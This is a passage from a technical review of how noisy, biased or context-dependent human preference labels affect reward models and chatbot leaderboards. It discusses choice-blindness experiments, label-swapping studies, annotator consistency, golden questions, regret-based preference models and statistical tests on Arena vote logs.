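For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific and asked them each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs. On half the trials, a new page then displayed the chosen answer and asked for a written reason. On four trials per person, it displayed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap. In the original 2005 experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

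Wu's participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials (9%). One participant chose an answer explaining how people came to associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swap took place after participants had made their choices, so it tests how well they remember those choices and how attached they are to them. Someone who compared two answers carefully and picked the better one has given a good label, even if they fail to notice the wrong text a moment later. The 91% figure therefore does not mean that 91% of such labels are worthless.

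The written reasons also suggest that participants kept more of their original judgment than the headline figure implies. In 35% of the swap trials, the reason matched the answer the participant had chosen, and in another 36% it was too vague to match either answer (for example, "Good response. I like it"). Only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the substituted answer. Nine participants also noticed the trick without objecting to any of the swaps, and described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

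The result fits weak preferences best. If two answers seem about equally good, a person has little reason to remember which one they picked and can defend either. In the formula from the first section, this corresponds to a reward difference near zero or a low β, which makes their choices very noisy. But people might also miss swaps on pairs where they had a clear preference. Giving the same people the same pairs a week later would help distinguish these cases, and Wu lists this as future work.

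The swaps do show that people's stated reasons are weak evidence of why they chose. Wu recalls an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, which is a context effect. None mentioned position, and they cited differences in quality that did not exist. A developer who tried to detect such effects by asking annotators for their reasons would probably miss them.

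### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much wrong labels harm reward models, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (about 160,000 training pairs). Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of these pairs, trained reward models on the result and tested them on pairs with the original labels.

The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, fell much more slowly. These are the results for the smaller model:

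| Labels swapped at random | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently than after training on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If 95% of annotators choose A over B, the log-odds are 2.94. Swapping 16% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 0.84 × 95% + 0.16 × 5% = 80.6% and the log-odds to 1.42, about half. A 60% majority shrinks to 56.8%, and its log-odds fall by only a third. A keeps its majority in both cases, as it would with any share of swaps below 50%. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect this random noise, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. The noise still does some harm, because it shrinks large differences in reward more than small ones.

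Noise in the labels can also make a reward model more biased toward longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 after training on the original labels and 0.29 after 30% of them were swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information about quality, yet the model still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

Wu then swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the widest gaps changed 23% of the model's rankings, while swapping those on the pairs with the narrowest gaps changed 40%. This result needs replication, because one might expect wrong labels on obvious pairs to change more rankings, since they contradict the patterns that are easiest to learn. It also doesn't show the effect of annotators who can't decide between two close answers, because they would choose the worse answer about half of the time,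 whereas Wu reversed every label on the close pairs.

To judge whether the noise in real datasets is near a harmful level, one needs to know how many labels are wrong. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in Anthropic's data are wrong, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If both groups had the same preferences and made independent errors at that rate, they would agree on 75–82% of pairs. Each group would have to be wrong on about a quarter of pairs for errors alone to reduce agreement to 63%. Wu's own participants agreed with the original labels only 56% of the time. Either errors are more common than Wu assumes, or people want different things. Agreement rates between people can't show which explanation is right, but having the same person judge the same pairs more than once can help.

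### Asking annotators again

Few preference datasets contain repeated judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues found some in PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to chatbots and score their replies on a 100-point scale. They sort annotators' responses into four types, including the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often almost unrelated.

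The table shows how Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to identical replies from the same chatbot.

| Type | Explanation | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference to report | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
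| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that is not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

In this report's terms, non-attitudes and misreadings are mostly noise. Constructed preferences are context effects if something outside the reply determines what stands out to the labeler.

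The 44 cases are examples of inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected pairs of scores at least 15 points apart. They started with 136 such pairs that had similar prompts, according to a program that converts texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The chatbot's reply was also the same in only 65 of these pairs, so the person may have had good reason to give different scores in the other 71.

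The classification also depends on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues, who coded a case as a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a reasonable preference behind the scores. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this category. They see the close link between content and type as support for their scheme, but they used content to help assign the types. They also accept that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

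Inconsistent scores don't necessarily mean inconsistent choices. Someone who gives a reply 87 one day and 54 on another may be stricter the second time and still prefer it to the alternative.

### The same request in different words

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar requests and found seven. One researcher judged three of these pairs to be equivalent. A person's ratings of two equivalent requests were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases.

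| Topic of the two requests | Average rating of version A | Average rating of version B | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

The three pairs suggest different explanations. On the security pair, upward and downward changes in ratings roughly cancelled out, so the averages barely differ. This looks like noise, although individuals may have consistent but opposing views about which wording is more worrying. On the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points, so the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. That could be a context effect. But version A mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, while version B mentions maximizing power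 and suppressing automatic shutdown, and an annotator could reasonably consider one more dangerous. The Goldman Sachs pair is a weak test because nearly everyone found both questions harmless.

A comparison with identical requests would help separate noise from sensitivity to wording. If people's ratings of the same request also differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, the change of wording would explain none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people about two reworded pairs and found a statistically significant shift on one. That sample is too small to estimate the typical size of such effects.

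In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one request clearly worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. People rated the supposedly milder request at least 15 points higher in about 8% of cases. Subtle differences in wording are harder to blame here, but a mistake or a different view of what makes a request harmful could still explain these ratings.

### Consistency or strictness

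Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because less consistent annotators judge more permissively.

This analysis measures consistency differently, without repeating or rewording requests. It divides the variance of each annotator's ratings of different requests on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance of the same person's ratings of randomly chosen requests. A high ratio counts as inconsistency. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator should rate them differently.

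The upper limit of the scale could also make strict annotators look consistent. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five requests on a theme at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A stricter one would add 30 points to each, but the scale stops at 100, so the ratings become 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls from 200 to 16, although both annotators are equally stable. Dividing by each person's variance across random requests corrects for people who use little of the scale everywhere, but not fully for ratings that pile up at 100 on the most harmful themes.

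Using a statistical model of this measure, Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated that the theme accounts for about half of the variation that personal traits do not explain, and stable differences between annotators for about a ninth. One would expect this if requests on some themes simply vary more in harmfulness than requests on others.

Ghafouri and colleagues found the reversed verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with ratings above 50 counted as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. Verdicts therefore depend on which half votes, but a fair test of filtering would also include halves chosen at random. The results are good evidence of heterogeneity, meaning that some annotators are stricter than others, but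 weaker evidence that the strict ones have more genuine preferences.

### Hidden checks of effort

Some inconsistent annotators may not be paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but the strength of this reply depends on how good the checks are. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of check in an experiment with 90 annotators.

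Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of attention check for annotators. The first, common in surveys, tells the person which option to select. The second, a "golden question", is an ordinary pair of answers in which one is almost certainly better. For each kind, they compared annotators who answered every check correctly with those who made at least one mistake. The difference in the two groups' accuracy on the remaining pairs was larger with golden questions. An instruction to select the first option is easy to recognize, so someone can follow it and skim everything else.

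Golden questions also help show what kind of noise an annotator adds. Liu and colleagues describe low effort in two ways. A careless annotator may guess on some pairs and judge the rest properly, or may judge every pair with a lower β. The table gives the chance of choosing the better answer in each case.

| Difference in reward | Careful annotator (β = 1) | Guesses on 20% of pairs | Judges every pair with β = 0.8 |
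|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 98% |

The two kinds of carelessness look the same on the close pair, but on the clear pair the person who guesses makes about six times as many mistakes. A standard Bradley–Terry model can represent a lower β but not guessing, so these mistakes on clear pairs would make it underestimate the difference in value between the two answers.

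Annotators who are paid a bonus for good results on golden questions may work only as hard as they need to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes the bonus a much less reliable signal. If effort were fixed, the variance in who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. When annotators adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 4.5.

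Golden questions measure attention only if their answers are right. Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find pairs where one answer is clearly better, with experts checking the selection if necessary. On most of the datasets they examined, the reward model's choices matched human labels on over 90% of the pairs where its confidence was highest. But if a reward model has learned to score long answers higher, its confidence may be highest on pairs where one answer is much longer. Annotators who share that bias would then pass, while those who judge the content might fail.

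### Why annotators disagree

Two attentive people may still choose differently. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

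Disagreement at this rate doesn't prove that people want different things. If four people have identical preferences and each picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the divided pairs and listed possible causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
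| One answer is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The answers use different formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The request is unclear and the answers interpret it differently | 20% | 22% |
| The choice is a matter of aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| An answer contains errors or made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in individual taste, not annotation errors. Their finding on length is useful because other studies report that annotators favour long answers on average, and that average can hide people who consistently want short ones.

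But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. When three of the researchers independently classified the same new pairs, their agreement was moderate, about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference in length is also easy to see whether or not it influenced anyone's choice. When a request is unclear, two people may want the same thing but make different guesses about what the user meant.

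Stronger evidence comes from pairs where at least one annotator found response A significantly better and another found response B significantly better. These make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Random error on close pairs should mostly produce weak preferences, so these cases are more likely to involve different tastes, different interpretations or a serious mistake that only one person noticed.

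The scores from reward models trained on these labels mostly fail to reflect the disagreement. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer a 79% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. But on pairs where annotators were divided, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large as on pairs with high agreement. The same was true when they trained on every individual label instead of the majority. A language model trained on these scores would learn a preference held by one group as strongly as a preference everyone shares.

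### Judging results or decisions

Annotators can also look inconsistent or biased because the developer is wrong about what annotators are comparing. This matters most when the options are sequences of actions. The standard approach assumes that people prefer the sequence with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead prefer the sequence with less regret, which is the reward lost by not acting optimally.

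Suppose a delivery van pays 1 for every step and is five steps from its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But when actions have predictable effects,

regret = best possible total from the start − (reward during the clip + best possible total from the end)

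The best possible total from the start is −5. The van that moved toward the destination has three steps left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other van has seven steps left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards and collected 1,812 choices from 50 participants, each between two clips. They scored each model's predictions by average log loss, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, the standard model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The standard model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 54%, and the regret model gave them 57%. This advantage is small, and much of the variation in choices remains unexplained. When the difference in total reward between two clips was held constant, people still tended to prefer the clip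 that left the van in a better position.

This result does not fit neatly under noise, bias, context or heterogeneity. A preference for ending up in a good position would enter the extended formula as a pull b, because the clip's total reward leaves it out. But it isn't a bias, since a sensible person would care about it. If developers removed it as a bias, they would discard part of what people want.

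The model of how people choose also affects what can be learned from unlimited data. Knox and colleagues show that when people judge clips of equal length by total reward, adding a constant to each step's reward changes none of their choices. Changing the van's reward from −1 to +1 per step adds 4 to every two-step clip, so all comparisons stay the same. But a system trained on the new reward would avoid the destination for as long as possible.

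The problem disappears when people judge by regret. A clip has no regret exactly when it contains only optimal actions, and people never prefer a clip with positive regret to one with none. A developer with enough comparisons of every pair can therefore tell which actions are optimal. Unlike inference under the standard model, the proof doesn't depend on people making errors, but it does require them to recognize good decisions, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task.

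For single chatbot answers the distinction mostly disappears, because each option is one step. It matters more in long conversations and for AI agents that take many actions, where an annotator may reward a lucky result or a sound plan that failed.

### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the preference model, whereas developers usually change the model to fit people. They taught participants the rewards in the delivery game, randomly assigned them to conditions and asked them to compare clips.

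In an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, some participants saw each clip's total reward, others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but participants' choices became more consistent with the number they saw. The rewards were the same in every group, so this is a context effect. Developers can't show these numbers in practice, because they would need to know the rewards they are trying to learn.

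Researchers can train annotators, however. In a second experiment, participants learned to calculate either total reward or regret and practised choosing by it. Both groups then followed their rule more closely than the control group did. But the rewards inferred from the total-reward group's choices led to comparatively poor behaviour in the game. Training can therefore make choices fit a model better without making the inferred rewards more useful.

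The training did not always carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge a spaceship game with different rewards. People who had learned to use total reward still did so, but the choices of those who had learned to use regret fit the regret model no better than the control group's did. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and this group reported more trouble concentrating. Each group in the original training experiment had only ten people, so individual differences could have strongly affected the results.

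Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with questions that pointed people toward one of the rules. The shifts in people's choices were statistically significant for some combinations of rule and game but not for others. Where shifts occurred, people chose differently between the same clips with the same rewards because of the wording, so the labels partly reflect what annotators think the question is about. None of these experiments tested a confident tone or a time limit, so they can't show how much either affects annotators.

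Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it a norm. This change is a distortion if the developer wants to know what these people would choose for themselves, but the changed answer may be more useful for learning how people think an AI system should behave.

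## Tests on large logs of chatbot votes

Most of the experiments on annotators involved a hundred people or fewer. Arena, the public website where visitors compare chatbots, has released much larger records, including a log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Logs of this size can reveal departures from the Bradley–Terry model that a small experiment would miss, but they contain very little information about the voters.

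### What an Arena log can test

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, and picks a winner, calls a tie or marks both answers as bad. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each chatbot one score. It reports the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the first chatbot from the fiftieth in early May 2026. By the Elo formula, the first should win 57% of its votes against the fiftieth, though the paper gives 53%.

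The options in these logs are whole models, and nearly every vote concerns a different request, so a model's score is an average over all requests and voters. If one score per model is enough to explain the votes, the log-odds of each model beating the next must add up to zero around every loop of models. This is easy to test because the logs contain many loops.

The Arena release that Moondra and colleagues analysed has about 89,000 decisive votes (votes with a winner) from 2025. It doesn't identify voters, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. Arena also shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't reveal how a third option would change a choice.

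Arena also chooses which models to compare. It pairs similarly ranked models more often, and it shows new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors. These choices can affect the fitted ranking, which depends on how often each pair appears when the log-odds are not additive across pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how unequal access to Arena's data and the removal of older models affect the reliability of its scores.

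### Loops that do not add up

Xing ran the loop test on an Arena release of 57,477 votes. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs, which linked 32 models. Linking 32 models takes 31 pairs, and each of the other 43 closes a loop that could fail the test.

Xing found the scores that come closest to the observed log-odds. The cyclic part is what no scores can reproduce. Its share is its sum of squares divided by the sum of squares of all the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. The cyclic share was 4.2% in the Arena votes, compared with 31% in Xing's three-option example, where the fit ranked the best option second.

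Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic share, because observed percentages never exactly match the true ones. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes on each pair as in the real data. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them were as large as the real one (p = 0.008). One score per model therefore does not quite account for the votes, but the misfit is tiny. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in the outcome of a fair coin toss.

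The result also holds with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each model, and loses significance when the analysis also includes rarely compared pairs.

A loop test on log-odds assumes that a logistic curve relates scores to votes. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test that also works with other curves, including the normal one. They prove that when every pair of n models has k comparisons, the smallest misfit their test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). The choice of curve probably explains little of Xing's result. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 83.2% of the time under the logistic curve and 83.9% under the normal one.

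Xing's theory suggests a different cause, that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The excess was largest for coding requests, where answers are hard to check (8.1% against 4.5% from noise), but this result was not significant by itself (p = 0.088). Mathematical requests showed no excess, which does not fit the theory well, since checking a proof surely takes as much attention as judging a poem. Xing does not claim that the votes establish the cause. They mix many requests and many voters, which can produce cyclic patterns even when everyone pays full attention, and they cover only the pairs that Arena chose to show.

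### Votes between related models

Bakshi and colleagues looked for a more specific departure. Language models come in families, with dated versions of the same model, several sizes in one generation, and successive generations from one lab. Choice theory predicts that people separate near-copies more sharply than their scores imply, and Bakshi and colleagues measured this by adding a multiplier k to the standard formula:

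log-odds of A over B = k × (score of A − score of B)

Bakshi and colleagues call k the decisiveness of a pair. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. If every pair had its own k, the formula could fit almost any votes, so they sorted the pairs into four kinds before looking at the votes. They set k to 1 for pairs of unrelated models and estimated one value for each of the other three kinds.

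| Relation between the two models | Pairs in the 2023–24 log | Decisiveness, 2023–24 | 95% interval | Decisiveness, 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Different generations from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

In the larger log, votes between two models are more decisive the more closely the models are related. The 2025 release has a thirteenth as many votes, too few to estimate the multiplier for each kind of pair precisely, but taken together its three multipliers differ significantly from 1.

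In Meta's Llama 3 family, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the 8-billion-parameter model. Their results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%. That figure would arise, for instance, if the larger model won 50% of its votes against some third model and the smaller one won 39.7%. Their log-odds would be 0 and −0.418, and the difference of 0.418 corresponds to a win rate of 60.3%. The observed 64.7% has log-odds of 0.606, which is 1.45 times as large. On the Elo scale, the larger model leads by 105 points instead of 73. The standard error of the observed percentage is only about half a point, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

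Correlated noise would produce this pattern, because fluctuations that siblings share cancel out. If a visitor happens to want a brief answer, for example, two long-winded siblings both lose appeal and the comparison between them hardly changes. With normal fluctuations of equal size, a correlation of ρ between siblings and none between unrelated models gives

k = 1/√(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, and 1.12 to about 0.20. These correlations are lower bounds, because unrelated models probably share some fluctuations too.

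The wording of the answers supports this explanation. Bakshi and colleagues measured how much two models' wording overlaps, giving rare words more weight. In the 2025 release, decisiveness rose by 12% for each standard deviation increase in overlap, and once the analysis included wording, family membership added almost no information. In the smaller 2024 release, formatting predicted decisiveness best, and family membership still added information. In both releases, similar wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did. These are correlations, and models that answer the same kinds of request, such as coding questions, also tend to use the same words.

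Several other explanations would make the multipliers an artefact, so Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis in different ways.

| Analysis of the 2023–24 log | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties count as half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks after each launch dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
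| English requests only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Coding requests only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

Arena's practice of showing new models against their predecessors does not seem to explain the result, since the multipliers persist when scores are computed weekly and when launch weeks are removed. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

Ties make the most difference. Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. If visitors who can't see a difference tend to call a tie, dropping ties would leave mostly the votes of those who can, and so exaggerate how well people in general separate the two models. Counting ties as half wins removes about half of the effect, though all three multipliers stay above 1.

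The MultiPref dataset pairs six models at random, so it avoids the problem of Arena choosing the pairs. Its multipliers were 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from the same lab, but both intervals include 1.

### Small changes in rank, larger errors in the odds

Correcting for these relationships barely changes the leaderboard. In the 2023–24 log, the correction moved models by 2.2 Elo points on average and none by more than 8, and no two sibling models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the scores.

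The error matters more to a company measuring how much better its new version is than the old one. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues had set aside for testing, ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Asking people to compare the two versions directly avoids the problem. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Votes against unrelated models left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many the company collected.

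It is unclear whether reward models have the same problem. They score one answer at a time, and developers often train them on pairs of answers from the same language model, which are very closely related. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in about 177,000 human comparisons of summaries. Pairs of summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 relative to pairs with one human-written and one model-written summary. But the multiplier was only 1.02 in the part of the data used for training. Among model-written summaries, people also judged similar ones less decisively, which is the reverse of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues regard this test as inconclusive.

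### Attention, similarity and mixed votes

Votes between near-copies are more decisive than usual, which Bakshi and colleagues count against limited attention as the explanation. Under limited attention, the rationality parameter β falls when the difference between two answers is hard to see. Near-copies differ in few details, so votes between them should be less decisive.

The result does not refute Xing's formula, because β can take any value for any pair. Answers with the same layout may also be easier to compare, just as two drafts of a contract are easier to compare than two unrelated contracts. But without an independent measure of how hard each comparison is, the attention account could explain either result after the fact.

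Perhaps neither account is needed, because mixing different requests can produce both Xing's loops and Bakshi and colleagues' multipliers, even if every visitor is attentive and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right for each request. Suppose half of all requests are for code and half are for poems. A chatbot's new version is better than its old one by 0.5 on both. A rival from another lab is better than the old version by 1 on code and worse by 1 on poems.

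| Comparison | Wins on code | Wins on poems | Wins overall | Log-odds overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version over old | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.500 |
| Old version over rival | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
| New version over rival | 37.8% | 81.8% | 59.8% | 0.395 |

The overall log-odds around the loop sum to 0.500 + 0 − 0.395 = 0.105 rather than zero, so no single set of scores fits. Based on their results against the rival, the new version should beat the old one 59.8% of the time, but it does so 62.2% of the time. The actual log-odds are 1.27 times the expected value, almost exactly the multiplier Bakshi and colleagues found for model sizes. The two versions do well and badly on the same requests, so the difference between them remains when all requests are combined, while their larger differences from the rival partly cancel.

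Bakshi and colleagues tested this by sorting requests into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for each topic. Siblings tended to do well on the same topics, but the multipliers did not fall. This makes broad subjects such as code and poetry an unlikely explanation, though requests within a topic still vary.

Differences between voters would have the same effect. If half of the visitors like the rival's style and half dislike it, the numbers in the table stay the same, with groups of voters replacing kinds of request. The topic check does not test for this.

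Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena voters do differ, above all by language. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair. A share this high is normal for close contests and does not require deep disagreement. In the Llama 3 example, where the larger model won 64.7% of the time, 71% of the votes cancel out. This would happen even if all voters had the same preferences and made random errors.

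Their comparison of languages is more informative. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 models on requests in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings fitted to one language also predicted that language's votes much more confidently than the overall ranking did. But Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. With 52 models to score, a ranking can fit 50 votes very well even if the votes are random. Grouping votes by language produced wider gaps between models than grouping them randomly, but that comparison is fair only if the random groups are equally small. Even a real difference between languages may not reflect a difference in voters' tastes, because a model may simply be worse at writing Arabic.

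*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also finds large differences between groups of Arena voters. It measures how often two groups have opposite majorities on the same pair of models. Small groups will often have opposite majorities on close pairs by chance, so this measure, like Xing's, needs to be compared with what sampling noise alone would produce.

If voters do want different things, no single ranking will suit them all, even after correcting the odds between related models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the top k models so that, for any model left out, no more than roughly 1/k of users prefer it to all k chosen. The method needs each user to compare roughly k pairs, or somewhat more, so a single vote from each visitor is not enough.

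### Why a third option reveals more

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that the options' utilities follow a joint normal distribution across choices, with unknown averages, spreads and correlations. They prove that no number of pairwise votes can reveal the correlations, because for three or more options, infinitely many such distributions predict the same result for every pair.

The reason is easiest to see when all three options have the same average utility. Choices between any two of them then split evenly, however strong the correlations are, because each option is equally likely to have the higher utility. Choices among all three do depend on the correlations. Suppose that the utilities of A and B are correlated, C's utility is uncorrelated with either, and all three fluctuate by the same amount.

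| Correlation between A and B | A chosen over B, A over C, B over C | A chosen from three | B chosen from three | C chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% each | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% each | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 50% each | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% each | 25% | 25% | 50% |

With a perfect correlation, A and B are always equally attractive, so they beat C on the same occasions and split those wins, like the two makes of red bus. With no correlation, the attractiveness of each option varies independently, and each wins a third of the time.

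The problem remains when the averages differ because there are more unknowns than pairwise percentages. Three options give three percentages, but after fixing the arbitrary zero and scale of utility, four unknowns remain, two for the averages and two for the spreads and correlations. Adding choices from all three options gives two more numbers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these are enough, for three options and for any larger number if people choose from every group of three. Combined with the pairwise percentages, these choices also show how often each full ranking occurs. For example, B ranks above C either when B is the best of the three or when the order is A, B, C, so the share of people with the order A, B, C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B from all three.

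Bakshi and colleagues add an assumption that lets them estimate, from pairwise comparisons, whether three kinds of pair chosen in advance are more decisive on average than unrelated pairs. They do not try to recover every correlation.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also tested how well the correlations help predict a person's choices. They gave each method a person's ranking of four options, and the method predicted which of two other options that person preferred. In one simulation with equal averages and strong correlations, a model fitted to pairwise choices was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while one fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time.

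The gains were much smaller with real data. When people had ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, the two models were right 65% and 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. For films and jokes, the best-of-three model did about as well as the standard one. Differences in average popularity already predict many of these choices. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The standard model's two-item menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model's menu was tuna and sea urchin, and more people found a favourite on it.

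A best-of-three log would not show where the correlations come from. Options can be correlated because one person's mood affects both, or because some people consistently like both and others like neither. Researchers would also need repeated choices from the same people to separate these two causes. Information about voters would help as well. HUMAINE, another chatbot leaderboard, has released 174,000 votes with the voters' age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*.

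### Menus of three answers

Because Arena never shows three answers at once, Bakshi and colleagues ran their own test with AI judges, language models that pick the best answer from a list. Eight models answered 200 English requests from Arena, and four judges from different companies made 138,400 choices, each time picking from two or three of the answers.

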